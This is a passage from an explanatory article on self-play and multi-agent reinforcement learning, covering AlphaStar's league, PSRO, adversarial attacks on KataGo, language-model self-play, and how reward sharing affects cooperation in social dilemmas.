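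The pool contains only strategies that the agent has already used, however well a program chooses from it. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, addressed this with a league of agents trained for different purposes. Its main agents, which were trained to beat every opponent, played 35% of their games in ordinary self-play and 50% against past members of the league, with priority for opponents they found difficult. The remaining 15% mostly guarded against forgetting, through games against old opponents that they could no longer beat.

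Other members, called exploiters, had narrower tasks. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. Hernandez and colleagues explain that an exploiter need not be robust against all opponents. A risky early attack that any prepared player could stop is still useful if it beats the main agent, because the main agent then has to learn to defend against it.

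Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, is a family of methods that calculate how much weight to give each past policy. The program plays every policy in the pool against every other and records the win rates in a table. It treats the table as a game in which each move is a choice of policy, and finds an equilibrium mix of policies. It then trains a new policy to beat that mix, adds it to the pool and repeats the process.

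In rock-paper-scissors, a PSRO pool that starts with rock adds paper next. Paper is the best choice from those two, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium mix is one third each, no new policy can beat it, and training stops. Duplicates do not distort this mix. If a pool contained 98 copies of rock, one of paper and one of scissors, sampling the policies evenly would teach the agent to play paper almost exclusively, whereas the equilibrium mix gives the 98 rocks a combined weight of one third.

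### Which methods still cycle

Hernandez and colleagues tested several of these methods on a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors, in which agents could see the last three rounds. They saved 100 versions of each agent during training and played the versions against one another for 30 games per pair. Ideally, every version would beat all the earlier ones.

| Training opponents | How later versions did against earlier ones |
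|---|---|
| Current version only | Beat the previous version, but cycled between winning and losing against others |
| Whole history, weighted heavily towards recent versions | Cycled in a similar way |
| Newer half of the history, evenly | Usually beat versions in that half, but lost to those just outside it |
| Whole history, evenly | Beat most earlier versions |
| PSRO | Improved at first, but versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26 |

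Hernandez and colleagues had introduced the recency weighting themselves to correct the bias towards early versions. An opponent's weight fell with the square of its age, so a version ten steps old was a hundred times less likely to play than a version one step old. They concluded that this may have overcorrected. In a game where an old strategy can always become dangerous again, the supposedly wasted games against early versions stopped the agent from forgetting.

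PSRO's poor result may have more to do with its settings than with the method itself. PSRO adds a new policy to its pool only if the policy wins often enough. When Hernandez and colleagues required a 60% win rate over 30 games, the pool grew to 332 policies and training took more than two days. When they required 85%, no new policy ever qualified. The first policy played almost at random, which is close to the equilibrium in this game, so no policy could beat it 85% of the time.

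The comparison uses only one training run per method, though the researchers describe the runs as typical. Rock-paper-scissors is also far more cyclic than most games. In Dota 2, a version from the first week of training plays badly, and playing against it as often as against a recent one would waste computation. OpenAI's scores suit both kinds of game better than a rule based on age, because an old version is still chosen as an opponent as long as it can win.

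Hernandez and colleagues also compared whole collections of saved versions instead of individual ones, and the collection from plain self-play did as well as the others or better. Strategy collapse had left each version weak on its own, but plain self-play had quickly produced a rock player, a paper player and a scissors player, and a suitable mixture of those three is hard to beat.

### Attacks on the Go program KataGo

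Self-play can leave a program exploitable even in Go, which should be a safer game for it because players can see the whole board and take turns. Some researchers had also argued that cycles like rock beating scissors become rare among highly skilled players. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, trains by self-play and is far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that beat it in more than 97% of games.

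The attacker trained by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network for its output on any position, but had no access to the network's weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

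The researchers then blocked early passing and trained a new attacker. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The new attacker let KataGo build a ring-shaped group and then surrounded it. KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. This "cyclic" attack still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

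The attacker beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who themselves lose to KataGo, so the rock-paper-scissors pattern persists even at superhuman strength. People can use the trick too. In the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek reported that Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, had won 14 of 15 games against a top program, apparently KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried one of them by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions with ring-shaped groups. For another, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the last, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, which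 can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Wins for a new cyclic attacker | Search steps per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 65% | 4,096 |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

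The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. The December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds of training KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But small changes to the shape or position of the stones, which a person would barely notice, could defeat KataGo again. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot legally recapture. That attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 search steps per move, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

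The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 search steps, but in only 4% at 4,096. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, so the researchers could not expose KataGo to many different attacks. They suggest that finding attacks with less computation, or using methods such as PSRO, might eventually fix the remaining weaknesses.

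There is some disagreement about the cause. In the forum thread, KataGo's developer said that the rival programs Leela Zero and ELF misjudged the same positions, and blamed the convolutional network, which passes information about a group's safety step by step along its stones and may go wrong when the stones form a loop. The transformer's defeat suggests that this is not the full explanation, and Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the more likely cause. The network may still contribute. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer designs and reduced the average probability of a successful cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. This is a large improvement against a known attacker, but KataGo's earlier defences also seemed effective until someone trained a new attacker.

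When the rock-paper-scissors agent's strategy collapses, it loses a skill it once had, and training against a pool of past versions can restore it. KataGo, by contrast, probably never learned to defend ring-shaped groups, because its opponents had the same weakness and did not attack them. Training against its past versions would have helped no more than training against the current one. Finding such a weakness takes an opponent trained to look for it, like AlphaStar's exploiters.

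The most recent network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo's website announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, but its ratings come only from games between KataGo networks. The site varies the opponents "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", which helps to detect cycles among these networks but cannot reveal a weakness they all share.

### Self-play with language models

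Researchers have recently applied self-play to language models, usually to improve general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker), and a zero-sum negotiation game. The current version of a single model always played both sides. Training on the three games raised the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight mathematics and reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games by a larger model raised the score to only 39.7%.

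Using one model for both sides creates a problem when one side has an advantage. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves first has the advantage, so a win by that player is weaker evidence of good moves. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the rewards for each role in each game and trained the model on the difference between each result and that average. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its reasoning scores fell from 44% to 40%.

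They also compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. A model that trained against random moves failed to improve. Models that trained against Mistral-Small-3 or Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite learned at first but then levelled off. Win rates during training followed different paths:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its version from 16 steps earlier |
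|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rising win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting one opponent's habits, while self-play kept the challenge constant. The smaller gains on reasoning tests support this. The self-play win rates add little, because a rate near 50% could reflect either steady improvement or cycling through strategies without improving. Results against an outside opponent are better evidence. The self-play model won an average of 59.5% of its matches against Gemini-2.0-Flash across six games, three of them new to it, compared with 18.7% before training.

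Later work suggests a smaller role for self-play itself. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 26 new zero-sum games, checked them automatically, then expanded these and the three *SPIRAL* games into 336 variants. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model playing these games against itself raised its average on 13 tests from 45.5% to 62.5%, and self-play then added 2.4 points. Training it to imitate the same larger model on ordinary reasoning problems instead raised the average to 60.8%, so most of the improvement probably came from the stronger teacher, with a modest further gain from the games.

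In both projects the model played only against its current self. That carries little risk in noughts and crosses, where good play always guarantees at least a draw. Kuhn poker is closer to rock-paper-scissors, because the cards are hidden and a player has to bluff unpredictably. A model that trains only against its current strategy could swing between bluffing too much and too little. Neither project tested whether training against a pool of past versions would prevent this.

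## What self-play learns when both sides can gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, it makes little difference which equilibrium self-play finds. All the equilibria give a player the same average reward, and a player who has learned one loses nothing against an opponent who has learned another. In a mixed-motive game, some equilibria can be better than others for everyone. In the stag hunt, for example, each player earns 4 if both hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. Self-play can settle on either equilibrium and is not generally guaranteed to reach the better one.

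### How the starting policy selects an equilibrium

Suppose one policy controls both hunters and chooses stag with probability p. As before, stag is the better choice only when p is above three quarters. If p starts at 0.8, training raises it until the policy always chooses stag, whereas a policy that starts at 0.7 drifts towards hare. If all starting values of p are equally likely, training leads to the worse equilibrium three quarters of the time.

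*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the same tendency in simulated self-play. Plain policy-gradient learning, which repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise its reward, led agents to choose hare from most starting points. An algorithm that accounts for how the co-player will learn tended to lead them to choose stag.

When agents train against a population, the result can still depend on the starting policy. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) also works in games that are not zero-sum, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. But if a PSRO pool for the stag hunt starts with a hare hunter, the best response is another hare hunter, so training stops there. Training likewise stops at hunting stag if the pool starts with a stag hunter.

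### Own reward and joint gradients

Researchers use "self-play" for two training procedures that can have opposite results. Own-reward training credits the actions of each copy of the policy only with that copy's reward. Each update treats the other copy as fixed, although the same network controls both, so the policy moves towards a best response to its current self. Joint-gradient training calculates how one copy's reward would change if both copies changed together.

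The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose both copies cooperate with probability p. Cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Own-reward training follows the difference between them:

3p − (1 + 4p) = −(1 + p)

This is negative for every p, so the policy moves towards constant defection. Joint-gradient training instead follows the slope of the average reward that each copy earns when both use the same p. That average is 1 + 3p − p², and its slope is

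3 − 2p

This is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so the policy moves towards always cooperating. The payoffs, the network and the opponent are the same in both cases.

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans et al., 2024) proves that joint-gradient training in a symmetric game is equivalent to training both players on their combined reward. A change in the shared policy affects player 1's reward through both players' actions. By symmetry, the effect of player 2's actions on player 1's reward equals the effect of player 1's actions on player 2's reward. The total is therefore the effect of player 1's actions on the sum of both rewards, which is equivalent to setting the reward weight λ to 1.

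In practice, a program estimates these effects by crediting the moves in sampled games with the rewards that followed. In the prisoner's dilemma, the credits are:

| Outcome | Own-reward training | Joint-gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 for each move | 3 for each move |
| One defects | 5 for defecting, 0 for cooperating | 2.5 for each move, on average |
| Both defect | 1 for each move | 1 for each move |

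When one player defects and the other cooperates, joint-gradient training credits both moves with player 1's reward. Player 1 is equally likely to be the defector, who earns 5, or the cooperator, who earns 0, so the average credit is 2.5. The joint-gradient credits of 3, 2.5 and 1 are half the combined rewards of 6, 5 and 2.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent learns nothing from joint-gradient training. Two identical copies each earn 0 on average whatever policy they share, so the gradient is always zero, as Aghajohari and colleagues prove. Self-play in these games therefore has to use own-reward training. A designer who uses the same training in a social dilemma should expect it to favour defection, at least when the players meet only once.

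Joint-gradient training doesn't guarantee the best outcome either. In the stag hunt, its slope is 8p − 3, so it leads to stag only when p starts above three eighths. The threshold for own-reward training is three quarters. With joint-gradient training, a policy that initially hunts stag a third of the time still ends up hunting hare.

Joint-gradient self-play can also produce agents that are easy to exploit. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a joint-gradient agent learns to cooperate unconditionally, so it earns 3 against its copy and 0 against a defector. Aghajohari and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate but also retaliate, so they trained each agent mainly against an opponent that approximated the best response to it. They added joint-gradient self-play to encourage cooperation between copies.

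In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with both parts learned tit-for-tat. Without the self-play part, they learned to defect first and then copy the co-player's last move, so two such agents defect against each other in every round.

A similar contrast appeared in the Coin Game, in which two players on a small grid can collect their own coins or take each other's. Agents trained with both parts earned 0.33 against copies of themselves, close to the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators earn. Agents trained without self-play exploited unconditional cooperators and didn't cooperate with copies of themselves. These results come from only three training runs per version, but they agree with the dilemma results, which come from ten.

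### Scarcity and teamwork in Gathering and Wolfpack

In games with longer sequences of actions, the outcome also depends on how hard it is to learn to cooperate or defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied this with pairs of agents in two grid games. Each agent had its own network, not a copy of the other's, and learned only from its own reward.

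In Gathering, players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect, and a new apple appears some time after one is taken. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from the game for a set period. Hits earn no reward directly, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition.

The researchers varied how quickly apples returned and how long a hit agent stayed out. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. These differences mostly appeared early and persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always increased it.

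In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close enough. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger, and when the capture distance was greater, which made it easier for the second wolf to share the reward. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Some pairs met before hunting together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

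Leibo and colleagues then changed the learning agents themselves:

| Change to the agents | Aggression in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| Larger store of recent experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

In Gathering, patience encourages aggression, because firing takes time and the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patient players can sustain cooperation because a defector loses reward later. When apples were very abundant in Gathering, even patient agents didn't learn to attack, because one player couldn't collect all the apples.

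A larger network helped agents to defect in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of each behaviour. Attacking in Gathering requires an agent to aim at a moving rival, while collecting apples peacefully requires little attention to the other player. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone.

Leibo and colleagues compared the incentives by pairing policies from the harsher settings with policies from the gentler ones and putting the average rewards in payoff tables. Most of the dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, and so were some versions of Wolfpack, so a payoff table alone would not predict that network size has opposite effects in the two games.

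The networks were tiny by present standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units. Larger networks could probably learn both behaviours in games this simple, so the effect of size may disappear. In harder games, agents may still learn whichever behaviour is easier before they discover a better one.

### From constant defection to cooperation

Own-reward training can also lead to cooperation if the prisoner's dilemma repeats and the agents remember the previous round. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove this for Q-learning in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. A Q-learner keeps a table of Q-values, which are its estimates of the reward each action will bring in each situation, including discounted later rewards. It usually chooses the action with the higher Q-value. After each round, it moves the chosen action's Q-value towards the reward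 it received plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action.

In this case the situation is simply what both players did in the previous round. Four policies matter for the proof:

| Policy | After both cooperated | After both defected | After only one defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Lose-shift | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
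| Pavlov | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

Always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov can all be equilibria, but two Pavlov players recover from a mistake. If one defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Lose-shift is not an equilibrium, but learners can pass through it on the way from always defect to Pavlov.

In the paper's main experiments, each player earns 3.6 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect. When only one defects, the defector earns 3.8 and the cooperator 1.8. With a discount factor of 0.6, permanent cooperation is worth 3.6/(1 − 0.6) = 9 and permanent defection is worth 5. Starting with joint defection and then alternating between joint cooperation and joint defection is worth 6.5.

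The proof requires optimistic starting estimates. With these payoffs, the estimate for cooperating after joint defection must start between 5 and 6.5. The estimate for cooperating after joint cooperation must start between 6.5 and 9 and exceed the starting estimate for defecting after joint defection. The players begin after a round of joint defection, and their starting estimates are higher for defecting than for cooperating in every situation.

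Suppose the estimates after joint defection are 7 for defecting and 6 for cooperating, and those after joint cooperation are 8.5 for defecting and 8 for cooperating. Without random exploration, learning proceeds as follows:

1. Both players defect and earn 2 each round. The estimate for defecting after joint defection falls from 7 towards 5. Once it drops below 6, both players try cooperation. They have reached lose-shift.
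2. Each player earns 3.6 for joint cooperation, then both defect again because defecting after joint cooperation still has the higher estimate. They alternate between cooperation and defection while that estimate falls from 8.5 towards 6.5. Once it drops below 8, they continue to cooperate. They have reached Pavlov.
3. The estimate for continued cooperation rises from 8 towards 9, so neither player has a reason to switch back.

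The switch to cooperation works because both players use the same table and so make it in the same round. A player who cooperated while the other defected would earn 1.8, less than the 2 from joint defection, and would learn to avoid cooperating. When both cooperate, each earns 3.6.

Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to agents that sometimes explore by choosing the action with the lower estimate. If exploration is rare enough and each update small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with high probability. But lose-shift counts as cooperative in the theorem, even though two players who use it defect every other round. In simulations with 100 runs per setting, small updates and rare exploration usually led to cooperation, but agents that explored 20% of the time never learned to cooperate.

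The payoffs also have to make a single round of punishment costly enough. Pavlov can be an equilibrium only if

γ > (reward for defecting alone − reward for joint cooperation) / (reward for joint cooperation − reward for joint defection)

In the paper's game, the right-hand side is 0.2/1.6, or 0.125, so a discount factor of 0.6 is well above it. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier, the right-hand side is 2/2, or 1, so no discount factor below 1 is large enough. A player who defects against Pavlov gains 2 immediately and loses only 2γ in the next round. The theorem therefore doesn't cover that version of the prisoner's dilemma, even though tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation in it.

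The researchers also tried Q-learning with a small neural network instead of a table. They first trained the network against random moves, which taught it to defect but also made its estimates optimistic, since a random opponent often cooperates. In self-play, it moved to Pavlov in about 6,000 iterations. This suggests that the shift from defection to Pavlov doesn't depend on hand-picked starting estimates, although the evidence comes from five runs in one simple game.

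A more serious limitation is that the proof by Bertrand and colleagues assumes the learners share one Q-table. They cite simulations in which Q-learners with separate tables still cooperated most of the time but kept switching between strategies, and the proof doesn't cover that case. This matters for pricing algorithms, the application that prompted the work, because rival sellers would not normally share a table.

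### When copies move in step

Switching actions at the same time helps two players escape joint defection, but it can hurt them in games that reward different choices. Suppose two players each choose one of two doors and earn 1 only if they choose different ones. If both use fictitious play, start with the same door and break ties in the same way, they will always switch doors at the same time and earn nothing.

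Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008) observed this kind of failure in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, which compared 11 algorithms on 600 two-player games. In 440 matches, an algorithm made exactly the wrong choice in every recorded round. Nearly half of these matches paired fictitious play, or an algorithm built on it, with a copy of itself in games that reward the two players for choosing differently from each other.

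Most of the algorithms earned less against copies of themselves than against other algorithms. The exception was Q-learning, which earned more in self-play and had the highest self-play reward of any algorithm. It also had the highest average reward overall, 0.714 on a scale from 0 to 1, though its lead over the next algorithm was not statistically significant.

The result is encouraging for Q-learning but doesn't confirm the theorem about the prisoner's dilemma. The Q-learners in Zawadzki and colleagues' comparison had no memory of the previous round, so they couldn't learn Pavlov, and each copy learned separately. The average reward also covered many kinds of games, including price competition and voting, so a high reward didn't always mean that the agents had overcome a social dilemma.

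### Past versions in the stag hunt

Mixing past versions into training can also change which equilibrium an agent learns. Suppose an agent now hunts stag, but some of its training opponents are old versions that hunt hare. The stag hunt's payoffs give these average rewards:

| Opponents that hunt hare | Average reward for stag | Average reward for hare |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 3 |
| 25% | 3 | 3 |
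| 30% | 2.8 | 3 |

With 20% hare hunters, stag is the better choice. With 30%, own-reward training leads the agent back to hare. These figures are illustrative and were calculated from the payoffs, not measured in an experiment. The share of hare hunters at which hare becomes the better choice also depends on the game. In Leibo and colleagues' version, two hare hunters earn only 1 each, so stag remains better until half the opponents hunt hare.

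OpenAI Five played 20% of its training games against past versions of itself. With the same split in the stag hunt, the agent could keep hunting stag even if every past version hunted hare, but only if its current version hunted stag more than about 94% of the time. If the current version hunts stag with probability s, hunting stag earns 3.2s on average, while hunting hare earns 3. A little random exploration could therefore lead the agent to hunt hare again.

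Prioritised sampling would make matters worse if it treated the player with the higher reward as the winner. A hare hunter earns 3 against a stag hunter's 0, so the program would keep choosing hare hunters as difficult opponents. Suppose 10% of the pool hunts hare, and a tie between two stag hunters counts as half a win. Under the (1 − w)² rule, each hare hunter gets a weight of 1 and each stag hunter a weight of 0.25, so hare hunters make up 31% of the opponents drawn. An agent trained only against these opponents would earn less than 2.8 by hunting stag, so it would switch to hare.

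Playing against past versions also weakens joint-gradient training, because changing the current policy doesn't change a stored opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the slope towards cooperation is 1 when both current copies always cooperate. Against a stored version that always cooperates, the slope is −2, because the agent can gain 2 by defecting. If such versions play more than a third of the games, the agent will learn to exploit them and will no longer always cooperate.

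A pool does less harm if the agent can tell what kind of partner it has before it chooses. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes tests of this ability, in which one agent joins seven others that mostly hunt stag or mostly hunt hare, and does best by hunting what they hunt. With 30% hare hunters, an agent that always recognised its partner's type would earn 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7 on average, more than it could earn by always hunting the same animal.

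## How much weight on others' rewards makes cooperation pay

Adding part of a co-player's reward to an agent's own can make cooperation more rewarding than defection in a social dilemma. The weight needed depends on the payoffs, the number of players and how well the agents learn.

### Competition and cooperation in Pong

*Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment in which two agents learned to play Pong, a video game where each player moves a paddle to stop a ball from getting past. The agents saw only the screen, and each learned by Q-learning with its own neural network. An agent always lost 1 point for missing the ball. The researchers varied the reward for getting the ball past the opponent, ρ, from 1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, which penalises both players equally whenever a rally ends.

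This is the same as varying the reward weight λ. Suppose that missing the ball costs 1 point and scoring earns nothing. An agent that scores then gets 0 plus λ times its co-player's −1, so ρ equals −λ. After training, the agents played as follows, on average over ten games:

| ρ | λ | Hits per rally | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| 0.75 | −0.75 | 7.6 | 129 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
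| 0.25 | −0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.25 | 5.2 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 1 | 655 | 393 |

Serving and rallying changed at different values of ρ. The agent that scores has to press a button to relaunch the ball. If it never chooses to, its occasional random moves restart the game after a little over 400 frames. The agents took about that long once ρ fell to 0, so they were no longer choosing to serve. Rallies became long only as ρ fell from −0.5 to −0.75. In the longest ones, both agents moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight back and forth.

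With any negative ρ, both agents lose reward when a rally ends, so both do best to keep it going. Yet at −0.25 and −0.5 the rallies were shorter than in ordinary Pong. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that their agents might have cooperated sooner with more accurate reward estimates, since they tended to overestimate future rewards. Even at ρ = −1 the agents rallied endlessly only some of the time, and the standard deviation of rally length was 543 hits. An incentive to cooperate may therefore need to be well above the theoretical minimum before agents learn to cooperate.

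### Thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

The theoretical minimum is easy to calculate for the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Adding λ times the co-player's reward gives the row player:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3λ | 5λ |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 + λ |

Against a defector, cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 5λ ≥ 1 + λ, or λ ≥ 1/4. Against a cooperator, it is at least as good if 3 + 3λ ≥ 5, or λ ≥ 2/3. Cooperation is better regardless of what the co-player does only when λ is above 2/3.

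Between 1/4 and 2/3, each player prefers the opposite of the other's move. Two agents with separate policies can then settle into fixed roles, with one always cooperating for a game reward of 0 and the other always defecting for 5. A single policy that controls both players and cannot tell them apart has to mix its moves instead. Own-reward training takes it to the point where cooperating and defecting pay equally, which is a cooperation rate of

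p = (4λ − 1) / (1 + λ)

Raising λ from 1/4 to 2/3 gradually moves the policy from constant defection to constant cooperation. At λ = 0.5, for example, it cooperates two thirds of the time.

Team spirit, the share τ of an agent's reward that comes from the team average, can express the same thresholds. With two players, each agent's reward counts its own score with weight 1 − τ/2 and the other's with weight τ/2. Dividing the second weight by the first gives

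λ = τ / (2 − τ)

The thresholds of 1/4 and 2/3 for λ are therefore 0.4 and 0.8 for τ. These thresholds depend heavily on the payoffs. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, both thresholds for λ would be 1/3, and there would be no range in which each player prefers the move opposite to the other's.

### Why larger groups need more sharing

Suppose each of n players can put 1 point into a common fund, which doubles the contributions and divides the result equally. With five players, a contributor pays 1 and gets back 0.4, for a loss of 0.6. The group as a whole gains 1, or 0.2 per player. With team spirit τ, contributing pays if

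−0.6(1 − τ) + 0.2τ ≥ 0

so τ must be at least 0.75. With ten players, the contributor loses 0.8 and the average player gains 0.1, which raises the threshold to about 0.89. The general formula is (n − 2)/(n − 1), so a hundred players would need a team spirit of about 0.99.

The reward weight λ rises much less because it measures the weight on each co-player separately. It goes from 0.375 with five players to 0.44 with ten, and never exceeds 0.5. With ten players, a weight of 0.44 on each of the nine others adds up to about 4, compared with 1 for the agent itself. So a λ that seems modest can still make an agent's own score a small part of its reward.

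### General measures of the sharing required

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) define a measure that applies to any such game. They add α times the total reward of all players to each player's own reward. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total is a Nash equilibrium. When only one outcome has the highest total, the level is the largest ratio of the deviator's gain to the fall in total reward, taken over all profitable deviations from that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 while the total falls from 6 to 5, so the level is 2.

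With α = 2, a player counts its own reward three times, once directly and twice through the total, and its co-player's reward twice. This again gives λ = 2/3. Apt and Schäfer prove that the main ways of modelling altruism convert into one another like this, so a designer can choose whichever is convenient:

| Game | Selfishness level α | Reward weight λ | Team spirit τ | Share of own reward kept |
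|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Common fund, 5 players | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Common fund, 10 players | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.20 |

In some games, such as Cournot competition, the selfishness level is infinite. Firms in Cournot competition choose how much to produce, and a larger total output lowers the price. When output maximises joint profit, a firm can noticeably raise its own profit by producing slightly more, while joint profit barely falls. As the deviation shrinks, the ratio of the firm's gain to the group's loss grows without limit, so no finite α is enough to remove the incentive to deviate. This calculation again leaves out the customers, who are better off when the firms fall short of that joint profit.

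The stag hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because both agents hunting stag is already an equilibrium, but agents can still settle on hare. If an agent puts weight λ on its partner's reward, stag is the better choice when the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/(4(1 + λ)). Sharing helps because this threshold falls as λ rises. Both hunting hare remains an equilibrium even with full sharing, since an agent that switches to stag alone loses 3 points without raising its partner's reward.

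Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, therefore set a stricter standard, which requires cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do. They consider only games in which every switch from defection to cooperation raises the total reward, which excludes the stag hunt above. Each player keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The symmetrical self-interest level, shown in the last column of the table, is the largest s that meets the standard.

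Dividing transferred rewards equally can make players give away more than necessary. Willis and colleagues describe a game in which each of three players in a circle either defects and gains 1 point or cooperates and gives the next player 3 points. Each player needs to influence only the player before it, whose cooperation benefits it. If every player keeps a fraction s of its rewards and promises the rest to that player, cooperating is at least as rewarding as defecting when 3(1 − s) ≥ s, so each can keep up to three quarters. If the players must divide the transfers equally, half of each transfer goes to a player who cannot help the giver, and each can keep only three fifths.

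The gap between targeted and equal sharing widens as the circle grows. With ten players, each could still keep three quarters of its own reward under targeted sharing, but only one quarter under equal sharing. Targeting does not help when each player's cooperation benefits all the others equally, as in the common fund.

For games without such a simple structure, the researchers find the best transfers with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. It needs one constraint for each player and each combination of the others' moves. In their tests, the calculation took 86 seconds for 17 players, and the time roughly tripled with each extra player, so the method is practical only for small groups with few possible moves.

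### Measuring the threshold in Harvest and Cleanup

Games with long sequences of moves have too many combinations of policies to list, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimate the threshold by training agents. They first train selfish agents, starting with one and adding more until the game is full. They then continue training while gradually lowering the share of its reward that each agent keeps. Their estimate is the largest share at which the group's final reward is not significantly below the best they measured.

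In Harvest, where apples grow back only if players leave some on the trees, groups of two to four selfish agents managed the orchard well, but groups of five to seven stripped it bare. In the larger groups, an agent that picked an apple got the whole benefit, while the loss from slower regrowth was spread over more agents.

With seven agents in each game, the results around the threshold were:

| Game | Smallest tested share that was too selfish | Total reward | Largest tested share that worked | Total reward | Equivalent λ | Equivalent τ |
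|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.33 | 295 | 0.29 | 540 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Cleanup | 0.29 | 4,173 | 0.25 | 4,613 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

At the end of selfish training in Cleanup, three agents cleaned the river at the start but left as soon as apples appeared. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples.

The estimates come from five training runs per game and depend on what the agents can learn. In Harvest, the seven cooperating agents collected less than a single agent did alone, so they would have done better if six of them had stayed out of the way. The method therefore finds how much reward sharing is needed to reach the best result this training can produce, which may be well below the best possible result.

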